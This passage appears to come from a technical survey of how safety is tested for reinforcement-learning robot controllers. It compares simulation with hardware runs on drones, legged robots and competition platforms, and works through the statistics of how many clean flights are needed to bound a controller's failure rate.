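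In simulation, the controller can compare each prediction with the exact next state, but on a real quadrotor it has only an estimate of that state. If the height sensor always reads three centimetres low, the readings before and after a step are wrong by the same amount, so the prediction looks accurate and S stays small. The drone would then fly three centimetres closer to the ceiling than its estimated height indicates. A hardware test that measures height independently could reveal this error.

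The two papers by Tsai and colleagues show a problem that flight tests might well miss. In both, an RL policy chooses among feedback rules that the designer has approved in advance. The April paper, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate Lyapunov function for each rule to prove that the rule keeps the tracking error bounded. This doesn't establish safety when the policy switches between rules, because alternating between two rules that are each stable on their own can make the system unstable if the switches happen at the wrong moments. Every policy still stayed safe in the simulations.

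*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, September 2026) requires a single Lyapunov function to fit all the rules, so the proof now covers switching between them in any order. The proof still assumes an accurate model and motors that never reach their limits. Tsai and colleagues tested the policy against simulated wind, model errors, sensor noise and delay, but real flights would better test whether both assumptions hold at the same time.

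### Putting every entrant on the same robot

Even when two groups use hardware, their results may not be comparable. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) points out that many real-robot RL studies are hard to reproduce because they depend on customized hardware or proprietary software. In the survey of robot hands, the papers that name their hand give 79 different names, though some of these may refer to the same design.

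A few competitions solve this by running everyone's controller on one machine. The IROS competition did so with a Crazyflie. The AI Olympics with RealAIGym, first held at the IJCAI conference in 2023, uses a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end. A controller has to swing both rods upright and balance them using a motor at only one of the two joints. The task is similar to the cart-pole but harder, and a failed attempt usually just leaves the rods swinging. Teams start in simulation, where the organizers also test robustness to noise, delay, wrong model parameters and similar effects. Selected teams then run their controllers on the real pendulum.

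The Robot Air Hockey Challenge, held at NeurIPS in 2023, is closer to a safety benchmark. A robot arm has to hit a fast puck while keeping its joints within their position and speed limits and its mallet on the table. The organizers scored violations of these constraints separately from success at the game, and ran the best entries on a real arm. They found that entries combining learning with prior knowledge did better than those that relied on data alone. A prior model also helped in safe-control-gym, but the air hockey entries had to cope with a real robot's delays and tracking errors.

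The competitions matter for rankings as well as for individual scores, because a benchmark is mainly useful for choosing between controllers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* warns that the order of methods in simulation is not their order on real robots. The drone results are mixed:

| Test | Order in simulation | Order on the real drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IROS competition, speed | Ekuflie led the harder levels | H², USTC, Ekuflie |
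| 2023 drone race, lap time | trajectory tracking, contouring control, RL | RL, contouring control; trajectory tracking never finished |
| 2023 drone race, success rate | RL, contouring control, trajectory tracking | the same |

The simple race simulation reversed the hardware order of lap times but matched the order of success rates. This is mildly encouraging, because success rate matters more when choosing a safe controller. But two random orderings of three controllers match one time in six, and a controller can finish a lap and still commit violations. A convincing test of whether safety rankings carry over to hardware would need perhaps ten controllers, all with violation counts from both simulation and hardware.

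### Constrained RL on legged robots

Some of the clearest hardware tests of constrained RL use walking robots. The constraints typically limit joint angles, joint speeds and motor torques. Brief violations mostly cause wear or heat, so researchers can test an imperfect policy without destroying the robot.

In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich compared several constrained RL algorithms for legged robots and then ran policies on hardware. They reported that including the physical limits in training helped the policies transfer successfully and reduced operational errors. Separate constraints also simplified training, because the designers no longer had to include every limit in the reward.

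Constraints as Terminations, a 2024 method from a French group, is even simpler. When the simulated robot breaks a limit during training, it may lose all future reward, and larger violations make this more likely. A violation with a 10 percent chance of this outcome reduces the policy's expected future reward by a tenth. The group ran the trained policies over obstacles on Solo, a small four-legged robot.

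These tests show that policies trained with constraints can work outside the simulator. They are weaker evidence that the policies will respect limits where a single violation does irreversible damage.

### What thirty clean runs can show

Real-robot experiments are usually short, and some papers don't report how long the experiments were. In the sample from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 19 of the 89 papers that used a real robot don't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty in their success rates.

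Suppose a quadrotor completes 30 flights without touching a limit. If its true failure rate per flight is p and the flights are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰

The exact two-sided 95 percent interval leaves out 2.5 percent at each end, so its upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.025:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/30) ≈ 11.6 percent

Thirty perfect flights are therefore compatible with a drone that fails about one time in nine. (The one-sided limit, which the earlier figures for simulated episodes used, is 9.5 percent.) The upper limit falls only slowly as flights are added:

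| Flights | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30.8% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.56% |

Getting the limit down to one in a thousand takes about 3,700 flights without a failure.

A small test can also miss a large simulation-to-hardware gap. The policy from Tan and colleagues collided in 0.44 percent of simulated trials and in none of the ten cases they repeated on the real drone. If the real collision rate had been 30 times higher, at 13 percent, the drone would still have had about a one in four chance of avoiding a collision in all ten cases.

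Comparing controllers is even harder. Even if one safety filter fails in none of 30 flights and another fails in five of 30, the difference narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a 5.2 percent probability of a gap at least this unlikely if the two filters are equally safe.

The calculations also assume that the flights are independent. Thirty flights on one afternoon share the same drone, calibration and still air, so they provide little evidence about safety on a windy day or with a worn propeller. The survey of robot hands found a similar weakness in tests on unfamiliar objects. Forty papers report such tests, and half of those papers used ten objects or fewer.

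Researchers can learn more from each run by recording how close the robot came to its limit. If the drone stays at least 20 centimetres below the ceiling on all 30 flights, that is stronger evidence of safety than 30 flights with a centimetre to spare, although both records show zero violations. The distances can also be compared with the simulator's predictions. They can't rule out a rare failure of a different kind, such as a lost radio link, that didn't occur on any of the flights.

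### Is simulation the right place to stay?

The strongest reason to test only in simulation is the number of runs needed. At five minutes per flight, including battery changes, 3,700 quadrotor flights would take about 308 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. safe-control-gym can simulate the same number of ten-second flights on a laptop in a little over an hour. A comparison on full-size cars might need millions of miles of driving, so a complete hardware test is infeasible for most researchers.

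The risk of damage is a weaker reason to skip hardware tests than it first appears, because obstacles can be virtual. A drone's ceiling, for example, can be a height limit set in software with two metres of empty air above it, and a motion-capture system can count every crossing without the drone hitting anything. Tan and colleagues measured intrusions into virtual obstacles in much this way. The method omits the physical effects of a real obstacle, such as the change in airflow near a ceiling, and it can't protect a drone that loses control completely.

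A simulator that gives every controller identical conditions makes results repeatable, but it also leaves out variation that real robots face. A claim that a controller is safe on real robots has to hold under that variation, including when the battery is half empty.

A group without a robot or a motion-capture room can't easily test on hardware. Shared machines and remote competitions help, since entrants only have to send in code. But organizers need time to run each submission and can't run thousands, so they still have to use simulation to select the finalists.

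Given these costs, it makes sense to develop controllers and look for rare failures in simulation, then add hardware tests when the paper's claim is about real robots. Even ten flights can expose a missing delay or a wrong thrust coefficient, because errors like these tend to affect every flight. But a few flights are almost useless for estimating how often rare failures occur.
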